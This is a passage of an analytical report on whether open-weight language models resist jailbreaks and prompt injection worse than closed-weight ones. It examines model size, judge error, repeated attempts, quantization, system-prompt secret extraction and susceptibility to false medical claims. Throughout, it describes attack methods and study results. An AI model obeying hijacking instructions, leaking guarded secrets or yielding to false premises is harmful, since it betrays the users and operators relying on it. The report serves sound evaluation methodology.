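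The type of test may explain why size mattered in the robot study and not in *HarmBench*. The robot study included models with as few as 0.6B parameters, and a model could safely refuse most of the instructions if it understood what they would do to a patient. A larger model is more likely to understand that, but this understanding would probably protect it less against an attacker who keeps changing a request until something works.

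Size is also hard to define because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each word. DeepSeek V3.2 has 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time. Compared with a Llama model that uses all of its 70 billion, it is almost ten times as large by total parameters and about half as large by active parameters. The total limits how much a model can store, while the active number determines how much computing it does per word, and it isn't clear which should matter for resisting attacks. Nakao and Takemoto left DeepSeek V3.2 out of their regression because it was the only model in its family, so they didn't have to choose between the two counts for it.

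Companies usually publish neither number for closed-weight models. They have good reason to keep a model's size secret, because competitors could infer something about its cost and design from it. In a study of how persuasive models are, UK AISI instead used estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Researchers could do the same for robustness, but errors in the estimates would leave some of the confounding.

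Capability is easier to compare, because anyone can give open-weight and closed-weight models the same test. UK AISI plotted models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, against the average success rate of attacks from a public competition run with Gray Swan. Attacks tended to succeed slightly less often against models with higher scores, but GPQA scores accounted for 9.7% of the variance in attack success (R² = 0.097). Knowing a model's GPQA score therefore reduces the typical error in guessing its attack success rate by only about 5% (√(1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.95).

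When a small sample shows a weak correlation, the true correlation could still be moderate. With 20 models, a measured correlation of 0.31 would be compatible with a true value between about −0.15 and 0.66. Most of the models were also leading ones, and a relationship can look weaker when the weakest models are missing. But other studies found results similar to UK AISI's. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the joint paper on the competition, found no consistent relationship between robustness and either capability or release date. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation with capability in Gray Swan's later injection competition. *AgentPerturb* (2026), which measured how much ten models' scores fell when something disturbed their work as agents, also found a weak correlation that could be due to chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were one point apart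 in capability, but on one benchmark, one model's score fell more than ten times as much as the other's.

These results limit how much of the gap between open-weight and closed-weight models capability can explain. Roughly,

gap due to capability = effect of capability on robustness × difference in capability between the groups

If closed-weight models are one standard deviation more capable on average, a correlation of 0.31 would account for about 0.31 standard deviations of the difference in robustness. In the robot study, where the standard deviation was 28 points, that would be about 9 points of the 49-point difference. The correlation comes from a very different test, so this estimate only indicates the rough scale.

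Release date is only a proxy for what developers have learned or decided to do over time. UK AISI's attack times rose from 10 minutes to seven hours for biological misuse, but progress was much slower for other types of harm and for open-weight models. A regression that gives every developer the same yearly improvement would not capture these differences.

### Incapacity that looks like robustness

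Many tests count an attack as successful only if the model produces what the attacker wanted. For that to happen, the model has to comply and also be able to do the task:

P(success) = P(complies) × P(can do the task, if it complies)

Suppose a small model complies with 80% of disguised requests but can carry out only 30% of the tasks. Attacks on it succeed 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of the time. A large model complies with 30% and can carry out 90%, so attacks on it succeed 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% of the time. The small model looks slightly more robust, although it complies more than twice as often. If its developer made it as capable as the large model without changing how often it complies, attacks on it would succeed 72% of the time.

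The 24% figure correctly measures how often an attacker would get working help today, which is useful to someone worried about misuse. But it is a bad measure of how easy the model is to mislead.

Google's Gemma 3 1B, the most resistant model in Cisco's open-weight study, may be a real example of this. But in the robot study, it was one of the 17 models with violation rates above 80%. The robot tasks needed only a few short commands, which even a very small model can write. If Google had trained it to be unusually good at refusing, the model should have done well on plain harmful instructions too.

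*HarmBench* deals with this by counting, for most of its requests, whether a model tries to help, however badly it does so. For requests to reproduce copyrighted text, however, the model has to get the text right. These are the only requests on which attacks succeeded more often against the largest models, which would be expected if smaller models couldn't recall the text. Tamber and colleagues instead began with tasks that every model could do. Before attacking reward models, they dropped any question on which any of the models already preferred a bad answer.

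*AgentPerturb* uses a third method, which suits tests that measure how much performance drops. It divides the drop by the original score:

relative drop = 100 × (clean score − disturbed score) / clean score

For example, if a weak agent's score falls from 20 to 10 and a strong agent's falls from 80 to 60, the weak agent loses fewer points (10 versus 20) but a larger share of its score (50% versus 25%). The weak agent therefore looks more robust only when the drop is measured in points.

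If open-weight models are less capable on average, their lack of capability makes them look more resistant to attack than they are, and the true gap in willingness to comply is larger than the measured one. This effect may be shrinking, since UK AISI puts leading open models only four to eight months behind closed ones in capability. As the remaining capability gap closes, attacks on open-weight models could succeed more often even if developers don't change how they train them to refuse.

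### Related models as evidence

The robot study's 72 models are less varied than their number suggests, because 17 of the 46 open-weight models belong to the Llama family. Some of these are medical models that other groups made by retraining Meta's originals. If Meta's training left a weakness in Llama 3, many of the Llama models will have inherited it, and testing all of them mostly confirms the same fact several times.

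Statisticians have a standard correction for this. If n models come in families of m, and ρ is the correlation between scores within a family, then

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The 46 open-weight models trace back to five developers, or about nine models each. If ρ, the correlation between results for models from the same developer, were 0.5, they would provide about as much information as 46 / (1 + 8.2 × 0.5) = 9 independent models. The 26 closed-weight models come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and would provide about as much as five. The formula assumes that each developer has the same number of models, so the large number of Llama models makes the true figure for open-weight models lower than nine.

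The value of 0.5 is a guess. Nakao and Takemoto estimate it at zero for open-weight models after adjusting for size and release date, so no correction would be needed. But with only four families, they could easily have missed a real correlation. In the poetry study, a model's developer accounted for about 95% of the variance on the larger set of prompts, so 0.5 may well be too low.

Nakao and Takemoto report a probability below 0.0001 that a difference as large as theirs would arise by chance, but their test treats all 72 models as independent. The most cautious alternative is to treat each family as one observation. The average violation rates were 13.5% for Claude, 28.0% for Gemini and 36.9% for GPT, which are closed-weight, and 63.4% for Qwen, 64.4% for Gemma and 80.7% for Llama, which are open-weight. If access were unrelated to the scores, the three closed-weight families would still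 take the three lowest places by chance one time in 20. The difference is probably real, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be with 72 independent models.

Test questions can be related too. Sarabamoun made more than 2,800 attempts on seven models, or about 400 each, but all were variations on ten basic requests. He gives a range of 36.4% to 43.6% for the 8B DeepSeek model. If attempts based on the same request had a correlation of only 0.2, the 400 would be equivalent to about 45 independent attempts, and the range would widen to about 26% to 54%. The 8B model would still look better than the 7B, but the difference between the 14B and the 32B could be due to chance.

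### Tests that could isolate the effect of publication

Testing one model before and after its weights are published keeps the size, training and developer the same. Such a test was possible in July 2026, when Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service from the 16th and planned to publish the weights by the 27th. UK AISI and CAISI assessed K3 during the service-only period (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). UK AISI also planned to compare K3 with closed-weight models once the weights were public, according to a passage quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026). Both exercises concern how good K3 is at hacking, not how easily people can mislead it, but the same timetable would work for testing jailbreaks and injections.

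Such a test would need two kinds of attack. A fixed list of attacks should succeed equally often before and after the weights are published. A different result would mean that the service and the downloaded files were not really the same system. A team of attackers would also work for a set number of hours before publication, using the service, and for the same number afterwards, using the weights. Any improvement could come from the weights, but also from practice or new methods. Davies says attackers come up with more sophisticated methods every time defenders make progress. The testers should therefore also attack a model that stays closed, both before and after the publication date. As an invented example, if success against the published model rose from 40% to 60% and success against the closed one rose from 20% to 28%, publication would account for roughly 20 − 8 = 12 points.

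This test would still not measure the effect of planning to publish the weights. Measuring that effect would require a model whose developer expected to keep it private and then decided to release it.

Settings can easily distort such a comparison. When Anzen Research audited K3, some measures changed several-fold between two configurations of the same model. The group also warns that some refusal figures reflect the provider's filters as well as the model.

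Another approach is to keep the weights the same and switch only the outer safeguards on and off. Nakao and Takemoto did this with a very simple safeguard, a reminder to behave responsibly that they added to the prompts of the 17 least safe models. The average violation rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%. However, one model, MedGemma 4B, began refusing 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%, which shows why testers should measure wrongful refusals as well as violations.

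Ideally, testers would run each model without a filter, then run them all with the same filter. Outsiders can do this with any open-weight model, but for a closed-weight model they need the company to switch its filters off. Otherwise, a comparison like CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 can't separate the effects of the model from those of the filters around it.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a test of OpenAI's o1-preview that shows how to make this kind of comparison fairly, although it varied the model's reasoning time instead of a safeguard. Forty people attacked the model at five levels of reasoning, in random order and without knowing which level they faced. The paper reports that the model was clearly weakest at the lowest level. Because the weights never changed, neither size nor training can explain the difference.

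Existing pairs of open and closed models from the same developer, such as gpt-oss and GPT-5, also differ in size or age. Ideally, a company would train one model, then finish training two copies of it, one to release and one to keep, using its normal process for each. Any difference between the copies would then be due to the plan to release one of them.

The closest comparison in the robot study is between 14 medical models and the general models they were trained from. The medical versions had violation rates 3.4 points lower on average, which could easily be chance, and only seven of the 14 improved. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their originals, while Meditron3 and OpenBioLLM were worse. The comparison holds size constant, but it tests a different consequence of publication, which is that other people can retrain the model. A hospital that downloads a medical version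 can't assume it is as safe as the original.

**Regression with developer effects.** An analyst with results for many models could fit an equation such as

success rate = developer's baseline + a × open + b × log(size) + c × date + error

where "open" is 1 for open-weight models and 0 for closed-weight ones. Each developer gets its own baseline, so *a* measures how much worse its open-weight models do than its closed-weight models of the same size and age. Developers that make only one kind contribute nothing to the estimate of *a*, apart from helping to pin down *b* and *c*.

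In the robot study, only Google has both open-weight and closed-weight models. Its Gemma models had an average violation rate 36 points above that of its Gemini models, but nobody outside Google can adjust this gap for size. The poetry study has three companies with both kinds. On its larger set of prompts, the open-weight models did about 12 points worse than the closed-weight ones at OpenAI, 14 points worse at Alibaba and 10 points better at Mistral. The average is 5 points worse, without any adjustment for size or date. With only three companies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28 points better to 39 points worse. If other companies varied as much as these three, narrowing the margin of error to 10 points would take about ten companies.

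## Whether attack success rates can be compared across models

A regression that pools results from many tests works only if the attack success rates in it measure the same thing, and often they don't. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain the problem with a medical analogy in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after two years, and 40% of patients on the standard treatment are alive after three. These figures don't show that the new treatment is better, however many patients took part, because the survival rates cover different lengths of time.

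### What has to match

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds. That probability is defined only once someone specifies what counts as success, which harmful requests attackers make, and what resources they have. Two rates are comparable if they estimate the same kind of probability and if each test measures its own probability accurately. Two-year and three-year survival rates, for example, fail the first condition.

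Testers should give both models the same goals, the same number of attempts, and either the same attacks or the same opportunity to develop new ones. They should also use a judge that is equally accurate for both models, and match the system prompt, the sampling settings and the endpoint (the service or local copy through which they reach the model).

Headline results can obscure differences in how evaluations define success. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release, states that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail once" in a test that counted only universal jailbreaks. An attack that worked on 70% of a domain's requests would not have counted, because the threshold was three-quarters. A model that scored zero could therefore still have a fairly high attack success rate under another definition.

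Even if testers send every model the same list of goals, the list may include harmless requests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Without any jailbreak, Llama 2 7B complied with 31% of the set and Vicuna 7B, another open-weight model, with 52%. Some of that gap may exist only because Llama refused more of the harmless requests.

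Even with good goals, some models may encounter fewer attacks than others. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the test report released with the model, describes an evaluation in which a browser agent encounters malicious instructions on web pages. Anthropic divides the number of successful attacks by the number each model encountered, because different models visit different pages and an agent too weak to reach the malicious page would otherwise look secure.

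### Repeated attempts

Attack success rates can depend heavily on the number of attempts. On a Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The model dates from November 2025 and is no longer a leading one.

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate after ten attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)^10, or about 38%, and after a hundred it would be about 99%. The second prediction is 36 points too high. The likely reason is that some test cases are much harder to attack than others, so one has to calculate the chance for each case and then take the average:

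success within k attempts = average, over test cases, of 1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds in that case. Suppose attacks never work in 37% of the cases, and each attempt has a 7.5% chance in the other 63%. The average is then 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. Other mixtures would fit too. Attempts can also fail together because they resemble each other. If an agent ignores one hidden instruction, it will probably ignore a reworded version.

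Assuming that attempts are independent causes less error when there are fewer of them. In the July 2026 figures quoted by Schneier on Security, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. If attempts were independent, the rate with 15 would be about 3%. For Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%, and independent attempts would give about 7% with 15.

The number of attempts also changes the apparent gap between two models. Anthropic tested two Claude models as coding agents using Shade, an automated Gray Swan tool that adapts its attacks to the target. These results are for the models without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before acting.

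| | 1 attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.7% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.9% | 87.5% |
| Difference | 29 points | 70 points |
| Ratio | 43 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

With more attempts, the difference in points more than doubled, while the ratio fell to about an eighth of its earlier value. Someone who wanted to make the gap look large could report either the ratio from fewer attempts or the difference from more attempts.

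The gap between two models' attack success rates can nearly disappear with enough attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success against one model and a 5% chance against another, the difference is 4 points after one attempt, 53 points after 50, and less than 1 point after 500. The ranking can also reverse. Suppose attacks on model A always work in 10% of cases and never in the rest, while each attempt on model B independently has a 2% chance of success. Model A has the higher success rate after one attempt (10% versus 2%), but model B has the higher rate after a hundred (87% versus 10%).

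Chouldechova and colleagues found that an earlier study of Llama 2 13B had compared success rates based on different numbers of answers. The study reported that varying the model's sampling settings worked 89% of the time and a well-known search method only 31%. But it collected 392 answers to each request for the first method, counting a success if the best one was judged harmful, and only one answer for the second. If each answer had even a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 answers would include at least one harmful answer about 98% of the time.

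They then asked Llama 2 7B a set of plain requests 50 times each, with the temperature (which controls how random the answers are) set very high. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best jailbreak in a previous study of the same model had scored 88%, although with a different judge. So an elaborate jailbreak may do little better than repeating a plain request many times.

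In a related experiment, raising the temperature hardly changed the success rate for a single answer, except at the highest settings, but it considerably raised the rate when the best of 49 answers was counted. A higher temperature gives more requests a small chance of success, which matters only over repeated attempts. Two studies could therefore disagree about whether temperature matters simply because they allow different numbers of attempts.

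The number of attempts can differ even within one source, so readers have to check it. Gray Swan's tracker gives the chance of a successful attack within one attempt for chemical and biological misuse, but within 15 for prompt injection. Figures can also be attributed to the wrong test. VentureBeat attributed the 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% to coding environments, but Anthropic's coding results for Opus 4.5 never exceed 17.5%, even after 200 attempts.

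The comparison also depends on the number of turns in a conversation. Conley and Chang found that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 had similar attack success rates in single-turn attacks (2.19% and 2.74%), but over several turns GPT-5.4's rate was more than twice as high (24.68%, compared with 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5).

The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the attacker. Someone with a private copy of a model can make thousands, while someone emailing instructions to a hospital's agent may get only a few before the hospital notices. Testers comparing two models should allow the same number of attempts on both, and preferably report results for several different limits.

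### Judges that make mistakes

Most large studies use a software judge to decide whether an answer counts as a successful attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared three such judges on eight types of attack against three open-weight models. The first counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second is a trained classifier, and the third is a language model, Qwen3-30B, that follows written criteria.

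Attacks that translated requests into languages with little training data had an average success rate of 96.0% according to the first judge and 2.7% according to the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's final answers and found that 31 just translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

The judge can also change which model looks weakest. These are the results for an attack in which another model repeatedly rewords the request:

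| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | 88% | 96% | 90% |
| Trained classifier | 60% | 44% | 34% |
| Qwen3-30B with written criteria | 8% | 34% | 20% |

Llama 2 is the easiest of the three to mislead according to the classifier, and the hardest according to the other two judges. With only 50 requests per model, chance could explain some of the smaller differences between models, but not Llama 2's fall from 60% to 8%. The study had no human labels for the answers, so it can't show which judge was most accurate.

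*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by researchers in Munich and Montreal, compares automated judges with people. The researchers used five methods to attack four open-weight models with 100 harmful requests from *HarmBench*. One automated judge picked out the answers that looked harmful, and people scored 6,642 of these from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. Four other automated judges then assessed the same answers.

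The four judges averaged less than 60% accuracy on a sample split evenly between harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time. The first judge also did badly. By the paper's counts, people thought only 1,437 (22%) of the answers it had flagged were harmful. The paper prints 78% beside that count, but this can't be right if each higher score was rarer than the one below it, as the paper also reports.

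These cases were difficult because the first judge had already removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. Judges would be right much more often across all the answers in an ordinary test. The study also can't show how many harmful answers the first judge missed. But reported success rates depend on the answers a judge flags, so mistakes among those directly affect the results.

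The errors varied between models. One judge was right about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of those from a 27B Gemma model. Answers from small models were slightly harder to judge in general. Chouldechova and colleagues show how such differences can create a gap between equally vulnerable models:

reported rate = c × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

where c is the share of real successes that the judge catches and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, attacks on both models really succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. If c is 76% and f is 16% for the first model, its reported rate is 46%. If they are 90% and 30% for the second, its reported rate is 60%. The judge has created a 14-point gap, even though its overall accuracy is the same for both models.

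This is two thirds of the 21-point gap between open-weight and closed-weight models on the converted prompts in the poetry study, which used three judges and some human checks. Judge error could therefore account for a good part of a gap of that size, but nobody has shown that it does. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested no closed-weight models, partly because sending them harmful requests often gets accounts suspended. Judge error could also make open-weight models look safer by comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which judges often marked one type of safe answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

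A judge's errors accumulate when an attack makes repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, and a model gives 100 harmless answers to each request, the judge will count about 87% of the requests as successful attacks. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each of 50 plain requests 100 times. The attack success rate was 100% with the judge that looks for refusal phrases and 50% with Qwen3-30B as the judge. With one answer per request, it was zero with both. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that made up to 10,000 attempts per request appeared to be the most effective method, but it ranked as the least effective after the researchers corrected for wrongly flagged answers.

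Judge error is probably a smaller problem for prompt injection than for jailbreaks, because software can often check whether an agent took the action the attacker wanted, such as sending a file or making a payment. This makes the injection evidence on open-weight models somewhat more trustworthy.

### One name for several systems

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and found that 53 did not identify their models precisely enough for others to repeat the work. A name like GPT-4o covers several snapshots, or versions released at different times. To see how much the choice of snapshot matters, Evertz and colleagues gave each model a secret key, told it to keep the key confidential, and tried 1,000 times to extract it, using 16 kinds of attack.

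The November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo gave away the key in 4.63% of attempts, and the January 2024 snapshot in 16.11%. A study using the later snapshot would therefore have reported an attack success rate more than three times as high. Other models varied less in percentage points, with GPT-4o's three snapshots ranging from 0.10% to 1.01%.

Copies of an open-weight model can share a name but differ in their level of quantization, from 2 bits per weight upwards, and people who run models on their own hardware often use quantized copies. Evertz and colleagues tested ready-made copies from two sources, Ollama and TheBloke.

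| Bits per weight | Llama 3.1 8B (Ollama) | CodeLlama 7B (Ollama) | CodeLlama 7B (TheBloke) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 70% | 67% |
| 3 | 23% | 41% | 70% |
| 4 | 17% | 15% | 58% |
| 8 | 10% | 14% | 63% |
| Not quantized | 21% | 18% | 19% |

Storing the weights in only 2 bits made all three models much easier to attack. But the 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 revealed the key half as often as the original, so quantization doesn't always make a model more vulnerable. Attack success rates for the two 4-bit copies of CodeLlama differed by 43 points. Since both use the same number of bits, the cause may be the quantization method or the way the software formats the prompt. A low rate can also be a sign of damage, since a model that can no longer follow the conversation may be unable to repeat the key.

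These models are small and old, and the effects may be smaller in larger ones. Still, a hospital that installs a 4-bit copy of a model can't assume that the test results it read about apply to that copy. Comparisons between open-weight and closed-weight models have this problem for both kinds of model, because outsiders usually can't see which precision a closed service uses.

A model's settings can affect attack success rates as much as its version does. When Anthropic used Shade to attack Claude Opus 4.5 while it operated a computer as an agent, without additional safeguards, attacks succeeded within 200 attempts in 28.6% of cases with standard thinking and in none with extended thinking. The test's 200-attempt percentages are all consistent with just 14 test cases, so the difference is probably four cases against none.

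### Which attacks, and where they came from

Developers can train their models against attacks they know about, so a fixed set of attacks becomes easier to resist over time. The attacks in the benchmark behind the 4.7% figure came from a competition on 22 models that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, according to Gray Swan (2025). Anthropic released Opus 4.5 seven months later and could have trained it against similar attacks, which was not possible for models released before the competition. Such training would make the model more resistant to those attacks, but may not protect it against new ones. Anthropic warns in the system card that fixed datasets can give "a false sense of security", and Zou makes the same criticism.

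Any developer, open-weight or closed-weight, can train against a public list of attacks. Private collections are more likely to favour large closed-weight developers, some of which get attack data through partnerships with testers.

Attacks collected on one model also make that model look too vulnerable compared with others. Suppose testers try 1,000 attacks on two equally vulnerable models, and 50 work on each, including 20 that work on both. If the testers keep only the 50 that worked on the first model, that model's attack success rate is 100% and the second's is 40%. Testing both models with attacks collected on a third would be fairer, as long as the third doesn't resemble one much more than the other.

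This bias can make open-weight models look more vulnerable. Researchers can run a white-box search on an open-weight model but can only test the resulting attacks on a closed one. Chouldechova and colleagues call these direct and transfer attacks. A gap between their success rates may matter to someone deciding whether to publish weights, since it partly reflects how much access to the weights helps attackers. But it doesn't show that the open-weight model would do worse than the closed one against the same kind of attacker.

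Gray Swan reduced this bias by choosing attacks that had worked on several models. But this selection leaves out attacks that work on only one model, so a model with unusual weaknesses looks safer than it is.

Adaptive tests avoid the problem by developing attacks against each model separately. Testers then have to put equal effort into attacking each model, which is harder than sending every model the same list of attacks. If participants in a competition give up early on a model that seems secure, it will look even more secure. Shade made the same number of attempts against each Claude model, but an automated attacker may still be better at finding some models' weaknesses than others'.

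Developers' own reports rarely allow a direct comparison. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four companies and found that Anthropic had tested Opus 4.8 with Gray Swan's benchmark, Shade and 129 browser environments of its own, while OpenAI had used an internal evaluation of connectors, which link a model to outside services such as email. Because these tests differ, the two companies' percentages can't be meaningfully compared.

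### Hosted services and downloaded models

Testers of a closed-weight model usually face some protection that a downloaded model lacks. This protection can differ even between one company's endpoints. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt.

Additional safeguards can have a large effect, but small tests measure it poorly. When safeguards were added in the computer-use test, the attack success rate after 200 attempts fell from 28.6% to 14.3% for Opus 4.5 with standard thinking, but rose from 85.7% to 92.9% for Sonnet 4.5. If there were 14 cases, the changes are two cases and one case, too few to measure the safeguards' effect reliably.

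Testers have to equalise the safeguards when comparing models, but when comparing products they can test each system as customers would use it and describe what that includes. A hospital choosing between a hosted service and its own installation needs to compare products, with the hospital's own filters switched on.

A comparison of attack success rates, done properly, shows how particular systems behave under a particular test. Suppose attackers get 100 attempts at each of 40 office tasks. They hijack an open-weight model, quantized to 4 bits and run without filters, in 24 tasks, and a particular snapshot of a closed-weight model, run with its provider's filters, in 12. A buyer considering those two systems for similar work could reasonably prefer the second. The result would not show whether the difference came from the weights, the quantization or the filters.

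## False claims, user pressure and altered wording

A nurse who asks a chatbot about a drug but misremembers its name may get a wrong answer, even though she isn't trying to defeat the model's safety training or hijack an agent. There are reasons to expect open-weight and closed-weight models to differ less on inputs like hers than on such attacks.

Outer safeguards rarely help, because a filter that looks for weapon recipes has nothing to flag in a polite question that assumes something false. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* quotes Girish Nadkarni, of the New York health system, as wanting built-in safeguards that check medical claims before a model presents them as fact. Web search is a partial exception, since a model that looks up a drug may detect a mistake in the question.

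Otherwise, the model has to know the relevant fact and be willing to contradict the user. Roughly,

P(misled) = 1 − P(knows the fact) × P(objects, if it knows)

A model that has learned more facts can be easier to mislead if it objects to false claims less often. A model that has learned 90% of the facts but objects only half the time when a claim contradicts them is misled in 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 55% of cases, while one that has learned 70% and objects 90% of the time is misled in 37%.

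A developer that plans to publish the weights might train the model differently, which could affect both probabilities. But public access to the weights doesn't make an honest mistake more persuasive. Inputs containing honest mistakes can therefore serve as what epidemiologists call a negative control, an outcome that the suspected cause shouldn't affect. If open-weight models also do much worse on these inputs, something other than white-box access must be the cause, and it may also explain part of the gap under attack.

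### False medical claims

In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested models' willingness to object to a false claim almost separately from their ability to recognize it. They asked five models to explain why a drug sold under one name was better than the same drug under another, using 50 drugs with both a generic and a brand name. A patient might ask, for example, why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is the same drug. The models had matched such names almost perfectly in earlier work, so a model that went along with the request probably knew enough to refuse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the answers, and people checked its grading.

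The researchers then repeated the requests with two hints in the prompt, permission to refuse and a reminder to recall the facts first.

| Model | Weights | Refused plain request | Refused with both hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | closed | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | closed | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | closed | 0% | 62% |
| Llama 3 70B | open | 42% | 92% |
| Llama 3 8B | open | at most 6% | at least 66% |

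With the plain request, the best model was open-weight, and its lead is too large to be chance. With the hints, the large open-weight and closed models did about equally well. Permission to refuse alone raised GPT-4's refusals to 64% but had little effect on the Llama models. A hospital that runs its own model can put such hints in the system prompt as easily as OpenAI can.

Retraining also worked on both kinds of model. After training on 300 examples of illogical requests and suitable refusals, GPT-4o mini refused all illogical requests about a new set of cancer drugs, up from 12%, and Llama 3 8B refused 99%, up from 30%. The retrained models also refused some valid requests, with GPT-4o mini complying with only 15 of 20 and Llama 3 8B with 12. These results suggest that a gap between open-weight and closed models isn't inevitable. They are weaker evidence that current open-weight models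 do better, because Chen and colleagues studied models from 2023 and 2024.

A false detail can also be part of a longer case description. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, planted fabricated details in clinical prompts and found that models often elaborated on them. They also found that a cautionary prompt reduced the errors without eliminating them, while changing the temperature made no significant difference. So although someone running a private copy of a model has full control over its sampling settings, that control does little to prevent this kind of mistake.

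In 2026, the same group published a much larger study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, covering 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts. The false claims came from social media, invented cases, and real hospital discharge notes into which doctors had inserted one bad recommendation, such as drinking a glass of cold milk every day to soothe the oesophagus. Because the basic prompt asked the model to identify incorrect information, the study tested knowledge more than willingness to object.

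Models accepted 46.1% of the false claims in discharge notes but only 8.9% of those from social media, according to Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements*. They became more likely to accept a claim when it was attributed to a senior clinician, and less likely when it was said to be widely believed. Across all three sources, that appeal to popularity cut acceptance from nearly a third to about an eighth, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*.

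OpenAI's closed-weight GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims overall, while Google's open-weight Gemma 3 4B accepted more than 60%. This 50-point gap is as wide as any for jailbreaks, but Gemma has only four billion parameters. Among models of known size, those under 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% on average, and those over 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. The models of known size were probably mostly or entirely open-weight, since developers rarely publish the sizes of closed-weight models. If so, GPT-4o's lead over open-weight models above 30 billion parameters was typically less than about 15 points. One mid-sized model had the lowest susceptibility of all in practice.

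In HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, the researchers nevertheless conclude that safety depends "less on model scale" than on grounding in facts and on guardrails. That seems to understate the effect of size, since susceptibility roughly halved between the small and large models. But the exceptions show that training can make up for some of the difference.

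Medically tuned models should be compared separately from general open-weight ones. Some did much worse than GPT-4o, and Dennstädt concludes from the study that medical training does not automatically make a model safer. MediPhi accepted no false claims, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. Averaging the two kinds of model would attribute the effects of other groups' retraining to the original developer, but a hospital choosing which model to download should still count a medical version's poor results against it.

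### False news

Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, did badly in an April 2026 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. According to Developments Today's *Prompt framing still breaks AI reliability*, which is based on reporting by The Decoder, NewsGuard took ten false claims about the Iran war from Russian, Iranian and Chinese sources. One was about an invented typhus outbreak on a French aircraft carrier. NewsGuard put each claim to Le Chat as a neutral question, as a leading question that treated the claim as true, and as a request to turn it into social media content.

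Le Chat repeated or supported falsehoods in about 10% of answers to neutral questions, 60% of answers to leading questions and 80% of answers to the content requests. The audit used ten claims, so these percentages correspond to one, six and eight answers in English. Six out of ten is compatible with a true rate between about 26% and 88%, so the audit shows that wording matters but measures the effect only roughly. The rate across all three kinds of question was 50% in English and 56.6% in French, a difference of two answers out of 30.

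The 80% figure mostly measures failure to refuse, since someone who asks for a false story written as a social media post wants the falsehood. The leading questions are the actual test of how a model handles false premises.

The audit is weak evidence about open-weight models, since Le Chat is a hosted product and Mistral makes both open-weight and closed-weight models. NewsGuard's figures also include no closed-weight competitor tested on the same claims. The figures have some relevance to private copies, since the French Ministry of Defence reportedly uses a customised, offline version of Le Chat.

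### Pressure from users

A user can also mislead a model by disagreeing with it. Giving in too readily is one form of sycophancy, a term researchers also use for other behaviours, such as flattery and encouraging delusions.

The sycophancy benchmark on Gray Swan's tracker might eventually show whether open-weight models give in to user pressure more often than closed-weight ones. The tracker's overview page lists a score of 17.0% for Google's closed-weight Gemini 4 Hydrogen, but no score for any open-weight model.

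To measure the effect of pressure, testers need to separate it from ignorance. In *PARROT*, Çelebi, El Hussieni and Ezerceli (2025) do this by asking each question twice, once neutrally and once with a false answer attributed to an authority. They also measure how much the pressure changes the model's probabilities for the right and wrong answers, which can show a loss of confidence even if the answer stays the same.

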